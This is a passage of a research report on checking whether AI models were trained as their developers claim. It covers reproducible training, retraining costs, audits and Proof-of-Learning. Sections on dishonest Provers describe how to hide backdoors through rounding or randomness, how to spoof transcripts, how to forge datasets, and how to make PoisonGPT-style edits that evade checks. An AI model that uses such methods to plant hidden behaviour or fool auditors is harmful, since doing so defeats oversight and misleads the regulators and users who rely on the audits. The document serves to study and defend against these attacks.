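They tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters (weights), from scratch and by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), but rounding without the log failed to produce an exact match.

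| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the Prover | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time for the Verifier | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |
| Corrections the Verifier made | About 25 | About 21 |

The Verifier used only a few millionths of one per cent of the log entries, but nobody can yet predict which ones it will need, so storage is the main obstacle. The GPT-2 test processed 512 tokens (the units of text a model reads) per step, which works out at about 35 kilobytes of log per token. At that rate, training even this small model on 400 billion tokens would produce about 14 petabytes. Srivastava and colleagues also list slow 64-bit arithmetic as a limitation, and they leave training on several GPUs to future work.

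The log also gives a dishonest Prover some freedom. If it knows which GPU the Verifier will use, it can work out where the two machines might round differently and choose the rounding direction it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because every available outcome still comes from the agreed data and settings. This seems likely but is unproven. The Prover has about 20 of these choices per step, which add up over a long run, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that tampering with randomness alone can hide a backdoor in some simple models.

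### Fixing the order on every machine

RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, removes the need for a log. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues built it for a system that settles disputes between hired trainers (*Verde*, 2025). RepOps makes different GPUs carry out floating-point operations in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, for example, a GPU can still compute many entries of the result at once and in any order, because they don't depend on one another. Order matters only for the sum inside each entry, so RepOps adds those terms one after another.

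The slowdown depends on the model and the GPU. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, training Llama-3.1-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, took 67% longer than with PyTorch's usual kernels. On the older and smaller T4, it took 374% longer. The much smaller DistilBERT took 258% to 312% longer, partly because small matrices leave much of the GPU idle when it cannot split up the sums.

Arun and colleagues point out that the rounding log works only if hardware noise always stays within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee. RepOps avoids that assumption, but the 2025 version worked only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU. Developers of large models use smaller number formats and many GPUs.

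For the smallest number formats, a fixed order of addition may not be enough, because GPUs from different makers round intermediate results differently. CertiSum, by Rhyner and colleagues, avoids the problem by making the sums exact. A 4-bit number can take so few values that the products in a sum are usually whole multiples of some common unit. If the sizes of all the products add up to less than 16,777,216 units, a 32-bit total never has to round, and every order gives the same answer. In their tests, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results met this condition. CertiSum checks the condition with a quick estimate and uses exact arithmetic to recompute any result that fails. For operations that would often fail, it uses exact arithmetic from the start.

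Researchers trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and on NVIDIA's GB200, and every bit of the training state matched. Compared with ordinary 4-bit training on the AMD GPUs, the method made each step take 11.8% to 60.5% longer with larger inputs and up to 77.3% longer with smaller ones. With the larger inputs, it was still faster than 16-bit training. The method relies on the 4-bit format, so developers cannot use it to train in 16 bits.

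### The largest runs

Gensyn's OPEN-1B appears to be the largest complete training run designed for bitwise checking on different hardware. Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for about four weeks. Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to many GPUs by fixing the order in which machines combine their partial sums. They also made every type of hardware round the same way and treat extremely small numbers as zero. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Its audit tool repeats a step on one ordinary computer by doing the work of all 48 GPUs in turn.

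Technical problems interrupted the run several times, and each time Gensyn restarted from an earlier checkpoint, repeated some steps and compared their hashes with those from the first attempt. This is good evidence that the cluster could repeat its own work. The evidence that other hardware could repeat it is weaker. Donaghy and colleagues describe no complete second run, and they want many volunteers to check individual steps because one machine could not repeat the whole run. Rhyner and colleagues note that OPEN-1B reports no replay on a different number of devices. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the result, because its business is training on computers that the customer has no reason to trust.

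The run was slow. Excluding the time spent on hashing, ordinary 16-bit PyTorch training of the same model was 6.8 times as fast on one machine with eight GPUs and 5.2 times as fast on six such machines. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, ordinary training was about 6.7 times as fast on six machines. This gap is far larger than the 67% that Arun and colleagues measured, at least partly because they compared RepOps with 32-bit training, while Donaghy and colleagues compared it with the much faster 16-bit training that developers normally use.

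Making training reproducible also reduced the model's quality. Reproducible 16-bit training would have been slower still, so Gensyn did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers. The final loss was about 2.6, with a difference of about 0.2 between this model and an ordinary 16-bit version.

Other groups have matched larger models over much shorter stretches:

| Work | Training | What matched |
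|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuning of GPT-2 (117 million) | Whole runs on three types of NVIDIA GPU |
| Donaghy and colleagues | OPEN-1B (1.61 billion), 80,957 steps | Steps repeated after restarts |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (8 billion), 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and several ways of dividing the work on AMD |
| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 2,100 steps in total | Replayed steps |

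Xia and colleagues trained only adapters (small sets of added weights), so their result involves less computation than the size of the models suggests.

For training on a fixed dataset, randomness therefore makes exact repetition harder to engineer but not impossible in principle. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) similarly calls bit-exact reproduction a "tractable engineering problem". The largest full run in the public evidence trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters, and only parts of that run were repeated. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, the evidence covers only short stretches of training. The most capable models are far larger. DeepSeek's kernels suggest that determinism is feasible at that scale on a developer's own hardware, but this rests on the developer's account rather than on repetition by an outsider. A Verifier would still have to pay for the second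 run.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers usually follow the initial training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the training data therefore doesn't exist until the model produces it. A rounding difference can change one word of an answer, which changes the words that follow, so the next update to the weights uses different text. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* compared two mathematically equivalent ways of generating text, which produced the same result in only 20 of 32 cases.

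Most systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to update the weights. The programs use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that this can impair learning, because the updates assume that the answers came from exactly the model being trained. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the project behind vLLM, a popular program for generating text, reports that the model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward once both programs agreed bit for bit. Developers therefore benefit from determinism even if nobody audits them, as they do when debugging.

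The generating program also groups requests into batches, and batch size can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server can therefore give different answers to the same request even if each of its kernels is deterministic. Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size solve this problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that they reduced throughput by about 61.5% in an early version and by 34.35% after the developers of SGLang, another text-generating program, improved them. SGLang's developers then worked with the slime project to make a reinforcement learning run fully reproducible.

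That approach works while everything happens inside software the developer controls, in a fixed order. Many systems are asynchronous: they keep generating answers with slightly old weights while the next update is under way. Which weights produced an answer, and which update used it, then depends on how long each task happened to take. Models also learn to use live tools such as web search, whose results change from day to day, and people asked to rate the same answer twice may not agree with themselves. To repeat such a run, the Verifier needs a log of these inputs:

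| Input | What the log would have to contain | Can the Verifier generate it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Prompt, seed, settings, exact tokens and their probabilities, hash of the weights used | Yes, with deterministic kernels |
| Timing | Which answers went into each update, in what order, and which the system discarded | No, but it can follow the logged order |
| Tool results | Each request, the full response and the tool's version | Only if the tool runs in a saved environment |
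| Automatic scores | Each score and the hash of the scoring program or model | Yes, if the scoring is deterministic |
| Human feedback | The answers shown, the rating and who gave it | No |

With a complete log, the Verifier can treat the recorded answers and scores as an ordinary dataset and repeat the updates exactly. It can also regenerate a sample of the answers to check that the model wrote them. It cannot regenerate a web page that has since changed or a person's rating. A dishonest Prover could invent such entries to teach the model a hidden behaviour, and the repeated run would still match bit for bit. For these entries the Verifier needs separate evidence, such as a signature from the search company or the firm that employed the raters.

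## What retraining costs and who could pay for it

A Verifier who can repeat a training run exactly still has to pay for the second run. For large models with published data, the computing power costs roughly $2 million to $12 million, at $2 per hour for each GPU. A regulator or a large company could afford that occasionally, but not for every release. Retraining the most capable commercial models would probably cost far more.

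### Estimating the compute

Three formulas give a first estimate:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

*GPU-hours = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)*

*cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour*

*ÜberWeb* (2026) calls the first formula the standard approximation. The 6 in it counts the arithmetic operations for one parameter and one token. Computing the model's output takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Peak speed is the number of operations per second a GPU can perform in theory, and utilization is the share of that speed that training achieves.

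Meta trained LLaMA 65B, a language model with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. Meta used NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which peak at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilization, the run should take about 970,000 GPU-hours. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,022,362 GPU-hours, which implies a utilization of about 48%. On 2,048 GPUs, the run took about 21 days.

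Huynh and Hardouin estimate that reproducing LLaMA 65B would cost $5 million, but they do not explain how they arrived at that figure. Dividing it by the GPU-hours Meta used gives a price of $4.89 per GPU-hour. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an openly released language model, assumes €2 per hour for the same type of GPU. At $2 per hour, repeating the training would cost about $2 million, so the $5 million estimate is reasonable only for a Verifier who pays a high rental price.

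Utilization is harder to predict than the number of operations. *EngGPT2* reports about 250,000 GPU-hours for 5.7 × 10^22 operations, which works out to 20% of peak speed. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which estimates what Brazil and Mexico would need, assumes 55.2% in every scenario. A government that budgets for 55% and achieves 20% pays 2.7 times as much as it planned. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) explains that operation counts leave out the time spent updating the weights and waiting for data to move through a GPU's memory.

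The Prover's logged hours are therefore a better guide to the cost of retraining, if the Verifier can trust them. The formula provides a rough check on those hours. Even at 100% utilization, training LLaMA 65B would take about 486,000 A100-hours, so a developer who claimed to have trained it in 300,000 would be wrong about the hours, the hardware or the amount of training.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the formula needs to count only the active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* does. Marin 535B-A23B, an openly developed model from the non-profit Open Athena, has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. Training it on 18 trillion tokens required about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Counting all the parameters would give a figure about 23 times as high.

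### What recent models took

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one training run. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The first stage, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 977,000 GPU-hours. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU, it would have taken about 780,000. The actual figure was about a quarter higher partly because of crashes and other engineering problems, which a Verifier might also face.

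The table compares this with other models. The hours for Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports about 100 days on 480 GPUs, which gives the figure for K2. The hours for DeepSeek-V3 are calculated from the $5.576 million cost that Ettinger and colleagues cite. The GPU types differ in speed and price, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

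| Model | Training data published? | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | Sources named | 1.02 million (A100) | $2.0 million |
| K2 65B | Yes | 1.15 million (A100) | $2.3 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 1.38 million (H100) | $2.75 million |
| gpt-oss-120B | No | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 2.79 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| Apertus 70B | Yes | About 6 million (H200) | $12 million |

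Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that Marin's largest model finished its initial training on 5 November 2026. Repeating that training at the speed Olmo 3's GPUs achieved would take about 1.8 million H100-hours and cost $3.7 million. Both figures could be higher, because GPUs training a mixture-of-experts model spend more time exchanging data.

Commercial developers rarely publish GPU-hours for their most capable models, so any estimate for those models depends on assumptions. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. At Olmo 3's speed, a run of that size would take about 7.4 million H100-hours and cost about $15 million. The cost grows in proportion to the number of operations, so a run of 10^26 would cost about $150 million and one of 10^27 about $1.5 billion.

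### The final run and the research before it

A Verifier does not have to repeat the experiments that led to the recipe. Touvron and colleagues estimate that they used 2,048 GPUs for about five months to develop the LLaMA models, or up to 7.5 million GPU-hours. The final runs for all four sizes took 1.8 million of those GPU-hours, and LLaMA 65B alone took 1 million.

The proportions are similar for *Pythia* (2023), a set of openly documented language models in eight sizes. Training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours. The researchers trained two versions of each, on slightly different data, and then had to train them all again, which brought the total to 544,280 GPU-hours. A Verifier checking only the largest model would need 72,300 GPU-hours.

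Published totals often mix the two kinds of cost. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, the start-up spent about $20 million on its Trinity model, trained on 2,048 B300 GPUs for 33 days. That comes to more than $12 per GPU-hour, so the total may well include other expenses. The $2.75 million for Olmo 3 leaves out most of the research, because the team developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. It does include some experiments. During one later stage, the team tried four learning rates (which set how far the weights move at each step), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, but a Verifier needs to repeat only the run that the developers kept.

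Some parallel runs do belong to the recipe. Olmo 3's developers trained two copies of the model on 100 billion tokens each and then merged them. A Verifier has to repeat both runs because the released weights depend on them.

### Which falling costs help

Faster hardware reduces the cost of retraining. At the speed of Olmo 3's H100s, LLaMA 65B would take about 400,000 GPU-hours instead of a million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $0.8 million. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast per GPU as in earlier results on the GB200. It also reports that software improvements made the GB300 1.5 times as fast within six months. These are a vendor's figures for its own products, but training is clearly getting faster.

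A Verifier who wants an exact match can use these gains only if the Prover designed the run to repeat exactly on other machines. That design can slow training severalfold, as it did for OPEN-1B, and cancel the saving from a newer GPU. The Verifier can instead rent the original type of GPU and run the original software, in which case the slowdown can be much smaller.

Better training methods do not reduce the computation needed to verify an existing model by retraining it. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that the base version of Snowball, another Marin model, beats the older Marin 32B on the benchmarks used at Marin 32B's launch, with a tenth of the training operations. But a Verifier who wants to know whether Marin 32B came from its published data still has to perform all the original operations, because a more efficient recipe produces different weights.

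Checking a given model therefore becomes cheaper as it ages, but by then most people may have stopped using it. If developers spend the savings on larger training runs, retraining the newest models stays expensive.

### Obtaining the same data

Storing text is cheap. LLaMA's training data takes up about 4.7 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Obtaining exactly the same text is harder. Touvron and colleagues name their sources and describe how they filtered them, for example with a program trained to recognise the kind of page Wikipedia cites, but a Verifier who follows the description will get a similar dataset, not an identical one. The sources also include Books3, a collection of books within a public dataset. Books make up only 4.5% of the mixture, but a Verifier who cannot lawfully obtain Books3 cannot repeat the training exactly.

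Ettinger and colleagues avoid the filtering problem by publishing both the tokens they trained on and the larger pool those tokens came from. If a developer publishes only web addresses, the Verifier must download the pages again, and some will have changed or disappeared. The developer may have a good reason for publishing only addresses, since distributing other people's text can infringe copyright.

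Privacy and copyright rules can also change a dataset after training. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they apply website owners' crawling opt-outs retroactively, removing pages from older crawls too. If more owners opt out later, a Verifier who applies the new requests will have less data than the developers used. Xu and colleagues therefore list reproducible versions of their datasets. Repeating the training exactly still requires the original version, including any pages whose owners have since objected. A regulator could keep a sealed copy, if the law allows it.

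Some training text comes from other AI models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Thinking Machines used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, among other methods, to generate synthetic data for its language model Inkling. The training data also includes public material that "may be subject to intellectual property protection". To repeat such a run, a Verifier needs the saved outputs but not access to the model that produced them. It needs that access only to confirm which model produced the text, and it can't do so once a provider withdraws a closed model. The provider's terms may also prevent the developer from sharing the outputs.

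Many open projects start from somebody else's weights. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a model for searching and summarising information. Its developers published how they trained it to do this, but they started from a model whose original training data is not fully available. A Verifier can therefore repeat the last stage of training but has to accept the starting weights as given.

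Repeating only the later training can be a reasonable compromise if someone has already checked the starting model. Apertus 1.5 70B continues from Apertus 1.0, adding about 2 trillion tokens to the original 15 trillion. A Verifier who trusts the earlier weights has to repeat only about 12% of the combined initial training.

### Machines, staff and energy

Even if the Verifier can afford the GPU-hours, it needs enough GPUs to finish in a reasonable time. The 1.38 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3 would take about 20 years on a single machine with eight H100s. The Verifier has to reserve hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once, with fast connections between them, and may have to arrange them as they were in the original training run.

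Some training runs use more than one type of processor. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes how the Marin team moved the model's training from one generation of Google's TPUs (processors designed for machine learning) to an older one. A Verifier using ordinary software would probably need both generations and have to switch at the same step to get an exact match.

Developers also change the recipe during training. The Marin 535B-A23B team updated the data mixture, changed how the processors exchange data and twice increased the length of text the model could handle. Dial marks these changes on the published loss curve. A Verifier needs the exact step and settings for each change, and without good records an engineer could spend weeks looking for them.

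Staff costs are smaller than compute costs but not trivial. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year. Those employees also do research that a Verifier could skip. If a repetition needs five engineers for three months at $300,000 a year each, their pay adds $375,000, or about 14% of the compute cost for Olmo 3.

Electricity adds little to the cost of retraining. Touvron and colleagues estimate that LLaMA 65B used 449 megawatt-hours, including cooling and other overheads. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $45,000, which hardware rental prices normally include. The environmental objection is stronger than the financial one, because a second run doubles the energy use without producing a new model. *LLM360 K2* presents open releases as a way to avoid repeating training.

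### Who could pay

The people who fund open models have different reasons from those who would fund retraining to verify one. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing power from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. Apertus was trained on a publicly funded Swiss supercomputer, and Arcee AI used its investors' money. All of this funding went toward new models, whereas a successful retraining only produces a copy of a model that anyone could already download.

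The money therefore has to come from someone who needs to know whether a claim is true. A bank or hospital group that plans to rely on a model for years might find $3 million worth spending, particularly if other users share the bill. But all the users benefit from the result, so each has an incentive to let the others pay. A regulator could avoid this problem by charging developers a fee, although a flat fee would be a heavy burden for small companies. Universities could check smaller models. Retraining the largest Pythia model, for example, would cost about $145,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

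Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud argue in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government retraining every model would have to spend as much on computing power as all AI developers combined. This estimate is probably too high, because developers also pay for experiments that a government would not need to repeat. But even a quarter of their spending would be far more than most regulators could afford.

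### Retraining a random sample

A government could instead retrain a few models chosen at random and punish any developer whose claim turns out to be false. Choi and colleagues assume a Prover who lies only if it expects, with high probability, to get away with it. For a Prover who thinks purely in terms of money, lying does not pay if

*p × d × F > G*

where *p* is the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit exposes the lie, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from lying.

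Suppose a developer saves $10 million in licence fees by training on pirated books and declares that it used only licensed ones. The regulator oversees 40 models a year, each of which costs $3 million to retrain, and an audit exposes this kind of lie 90% of the time. The regulator can then choose between more audits and higher penalties:

| Models retrained each year | Audit probability | Cost of the audits | Penalty must exceed |
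|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | $6 million | $222 million |
| 4 | 10% | $12 million | $111 million |
| 10 | 25% | $30 million | $44 million |
| 40 | 100% | $120 million | $11 million |

Retraining four models looks like a good bargain only if the regulator can collect a $111 million fine. A start-up with $40 million cannot pay that much, so a fine above $40 million would not deter it further. To deter this company, the regulator would have to audit at least 28% of models or use other penalties, such as a ban on selling the model or personal liability for executives.

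The result depends even more on *d*. If hardware noise forces the Verifier to accept weights that only approximately match, an audit may miss a small lie. With a 5% chance of detection and a 10% chance of an audit, the penalty in this example would have to exceed $2 billion. Noise can also make an honest developer fail, and a court is unlikely to approve a ruinous fine when there might be an innocent explanation. Large penalties therefore require training runs that repeat exactly, or at least a well-tested margin of error.

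Another difficulty is that some models cost far more to retrain than others. If one of the 40 models took 10^26 operations, retraining it would cost about $150 million, more than retraining all the others put together. A regulator with a fixed budget would be tempted to leave it out, even though false claims about the largest models may do the most harm. If the regulator did so, the developer would know that *p* is zero for that model. For the largest models, the regulator would need either a special budget or a cheaper check, such as retraining selected segments.

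For random audits, developers should also submit hashes of the weights, data and code before the regulator draws the sample, so that nobody can fabricate a record after being selected. A developer who has lost the data or refuses to hand it over should fail the audit, since otherwise a developer who lied could escape the penalty by deleting the data. Even then, the formula works only if a realistic penalty can outweigh what the Prover gains by lying, which might not be possible for a state hiding a military model.

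### From reproducible releases to actual repetitions

Retraining by the original developer is useful but not an independent check. Pythia's developers, for example, trained their whole set of models twice, but an outsider has to trust them about both runs.

Outsiders now have much better materials than they had for LLaMA. According to the Google Open Source Blog, anyone can retrace or reproduce the training of Marin 32B, because the team logged its code versions, data and settings. Feuer says that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public on GitHub and Discord. Only a completed retraining can show whether these records are sufficient. Liu and Tsai found that the published information was usually insufficient even for quantized files, which are much simpler to reproduce.

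If an independent team repeats a full run, it should publish the hashes of its weights first. If those differ from the original hashes, it should compare the distance between the two sets of weights with the distance between two honest runs on different hardware. Similar benchmark scores would be much weaker evidence, since models trained quite differently can score alike.

A Verifier who cannot afford a full run could train several small models with the published recipe and use them to predict the large model's loss. Hall reports that Marin's methods predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%, and that a 129-billion-parameter model came within 1% of a prediction the team registered in advance. If a released model did much better or worse than predicted, the Verifier would have reason to suspect undisclosed data or extra training. But a developer could add a small amount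 of forbidden data, or edit a single fact as in PoisonGPT, without moving the loss outside the expected range.

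## Checking a run in parts from its saved checkpoints

A Verifier without the resources to retrain a whole model can retrain selected segments. It loads one of the Prover's checkpoints, trains on the data that the Prover says came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. This takes a fraction of the compute needed to repeat the full run and usually exposes a false claim that affects much of the run. A false claim that affects only a small part of training, such as a few added documents, is much more likely to go undetected.

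### Proof-of-Learning

Most work on this approach builds on a procedure by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. One of their aims was to settle disputes over ownership, in which a thief claims to have trained a stolen model. The real owner can show how training unfolded, whereas the thief has only the finished weights. During training, the Prover saves:

- the weights after every *k* steps
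- a list of the examples in each batch, with a hash of those examples
- the settings for each step, such as the learning rate

This record is a training transcript. The Prover encrypts it so that only the Verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it so that nobody can copy it and claim to have published it first. The Verifier checks it in four steps:

1. It examines the starting weights. If the Prover says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the distribution that the training code should have drawn them from. If training continued from an existing model, that model needs a transcript of its own.
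2. It measures how far the weights moved in each segment and picks the largest movements in each epoch (one pass through the training data). Honest training tends to move the weights gradually, so a large jump may be a sign of fabrication.
3. It retrains those segments from the saved weights, using the listed examples and settings.
4. It accepts a segment if the distance between its own weights and the Prover's is no more than a tolerance, *δ*.

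The test of the starting weights can detect even a little training. When Jia and colleagues trained two image-recognition models, the test rejected the smaller model's weights after an average of seven steps and the larger model's after one. A thief therefore cannot simply present a partly trained model as a random starting point.

The tolerance has to be larger than the effect of hardware noise but smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller model, noise came to about 0.1% of that distance over a single step and about 96% over the whole run of 200 epochs, even with the same data, order and starting weights. An honest repetition of the whole run ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would, so the Verifier has to compare short segments. Jia and colleagues concluded that nobody could reproduce a whole run, but Srivastava and colleagues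 have since done so for small models by controlling the noise.

Shorter segments require more storage. If the Prover saves one checkpoint per epoch, each segment is a full epoch (390 steps for the smaller model), and a Verifier who checks one segment per epoch repeats the entire run. With ten checkpoints per epoch, checking one segment in each epoch takes a tenth of the compute used for training, but the Prover stores ten times as much.

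Partial checking can also reveal more data than it seems to. A Prover with a private dataset can publish only the hashes and hand over examples when the Verifier requests them. But a run of 200 epochs uses each example 200 times, usually in a different segment each time. By Jia and colleagues' formula, a Verifier who retrains 1% of every epoch would see about 87% of the dataset. Training a language model on most of its text only once avoids this problem, since the Verifier sees only the text in the segments it retrains.

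### How a Prover can fake a transcript

A spoof is a false transcript that passes the Verifier's checks. Jia and colleagues argued that producing one would take at least as much computation as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) challenged this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* with spoofs that took less computation.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce one of those attacks, and found that another worked only if the Prover could choose long segments and a generous tolerance, which a Verifier can refuse. But they also developed new attacks that worked under many settings and took much less computation than the earlier ones. Several of the researchers had helped design Proof-of-Learning, so they had no obvious interest in exaggerating its faults.

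This check has two weaknesses. First, the Verifier has to tolerate some differences as noise, and a Prover can hide a false update among them because nobody has a precise enough model of noise to tell the two apart. Second, if the Verifier always retrains the segments where the weights move most, the Prover can arrange the transcript so that the Verifier looks in the wrong places. The Verifier can avoid this by drawing at least some segments at random after the Prover has handed over the transcript.

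Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. In particular, nobody knows whether someone who already has the finished weights could construct a plausible path to them with less computation than training takes. Fang and colleagues did not find a practical attack that exploits this gap. Exact repetition would remove the first weakness, because the Verifier could then reject any difference.

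### Forged datasets

Unlike a thief, who wants to avoid training, a developer hiding pirated books has already trained the model and holds a genuine transcript, so it only has to change the list of data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed how this could work in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step averages the adjustments from all the examples in a batch, so two different batches can produce nearly the same result. The Prover can leave the checkpoints alone and replace any batch that contains an unwanted example with one that doesn't. If the difference in results falls within the tolerance, the Verifier will accept the transcript as valid for a dataset that the Prover never used.

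In a paper on requests to delete personal data from a trained model, Thudi and colleagues concluded that neither the weights nor a record of the training steps that produced them can prove that an example was absent from the training data. A developer can at most show that it followed a procedure that excludes the example.

The method worked on a large scale for simple image data. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) forged transcripts that a developer could use to deny having trained on a particular image, even if a statistical test on the finished weights suggested otherwise. They succeeded for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They failed for unusual images, because nothing else in the dataset had a similar effect on the weights. A developer might likewise find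 it harder to deny training on a distinctive document than on an ordinary one, though Kong and colleagues did not test language models.

These results depend on how large a mismatch the Verifier accepts. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the noise in honest repetitions for several types of network, including transformers, which language models use. The forging methods often left mismatches several orders of magnitude larger than this noise. A Verifier who measures the noise first and sets the tolerance accordingly would catch these forgeries.

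A better forgery method might still leave a smaller mismatch. Suliman and colleagues report a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing methods cannot match a training step exactly. Suliman's group also examined whether any method could. For simple networks, they wrote the problem as a system of linear equations. The system can have infinitely many solutions, but a forger needs one that is also valid data, such as an image whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 255. Suliman's group conjectures that finding such a solution may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

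*The Measure of Deception* (2025) reaches a related result for linear regression and one-layer networks. As the Verifier tightens the tolerance, the volume of possible data that would pass as a forgery shrinks roughly in proportion. Forgery is still possible, though, and large language models are much more complicated than these models.

Finished weights therefore do not identify the data they came from. A full transcript with a tight tolerance is much better evidence, and it is better still if the Prover could not have chosen the data after training.

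### Fixing the data before training

Choi and colleagues build this restriction into a procedure called Proof-of-Training-Data. It is meant to withstand a Prover who is willing to spend more on the lie than it spent on training. They divide the task into two conditions:

- **Uniqueness.** The Prover must be unable to find a second dataset that would lead to the same weights if it trained on it honestly.
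- **Faithfulness.** If the Prover submits checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced, the Verifier must be able to tell.

For uniqueness, the Prover has to compute its random seed from the data:

*s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)*

Here *d₁* to *dₐ* are the training examples, *H* is a hash function, and ∘ joins values end to end. The last term, *r*, is a 32-bit number the Prover chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known programs turn *s* into the starting weights and the order of the examples.

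Suppose a Prover trains on licensed and pirated books and later wants to declare only the licensed ones. Removing the pirated books from the declaration changes the seed, which changes both the starting weights and the order of the remaining books, so the Prover's real checkpoints no longer match the declared run. The Prover could retrain on the licensed books alone, but that would produce a different model.

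The seed also prevents the Prover from designing examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. To design one, the Prover must know what the weights will be when training uses it, but any change to the example reshuffles the whole run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an example might have the intended effect whatever the weights are, but nobody has found a way to make one.

Deriving the seed from the data also makes it harder to plant the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which rely on tampered random numbers, because the Prover can no longer choose those numbers directly. It still has some control, since *r* can take about 4.3 billion values.

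An attacker might also search for a value of *r* that makes a false dataset produce the real weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for ordinary neural networks. Swapping units within a layer doesn't change the network's behavior, so a layer of 1,000 units has an enormous number of equivalent arrangements. Training from a random start is equally likely to end in any of them, and most are probably far apart. The argument does not hold for linear models, which reach nearly the same weights from any starting point.

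The Prover must know its data before training begins, but it can add more later. A developer that changes the data mixture partway through, as Marin's did, computes a new seed for the new data and continues training from that point.

### The memorization score

The Verifier also needs evidence that the Prover trained on the data in the prescribed order. Retraining every segment would provide it but would take as much compute as the original run. Choi and colleagues found a sign of the order that takes less compute to check. A language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues.

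They compare the model's loss on a training text with its average loss on validation texts, which the Prover has to leave out of training. The seed determines which texts these are. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorization score is

*M(d, W) = average loss on validation texts − loss on d*

A higher score means that the model does better on *d* than on text it has never seen. The Verifier computes the score at the checkpoints before and after the segment that should contain *d*. These numbers are invented:

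| | Before the segment | After the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on validation texts | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| Loss on a text from the segment | 3.25 | 3.05 |
| Memorization score | −0.05 | 0.10 |

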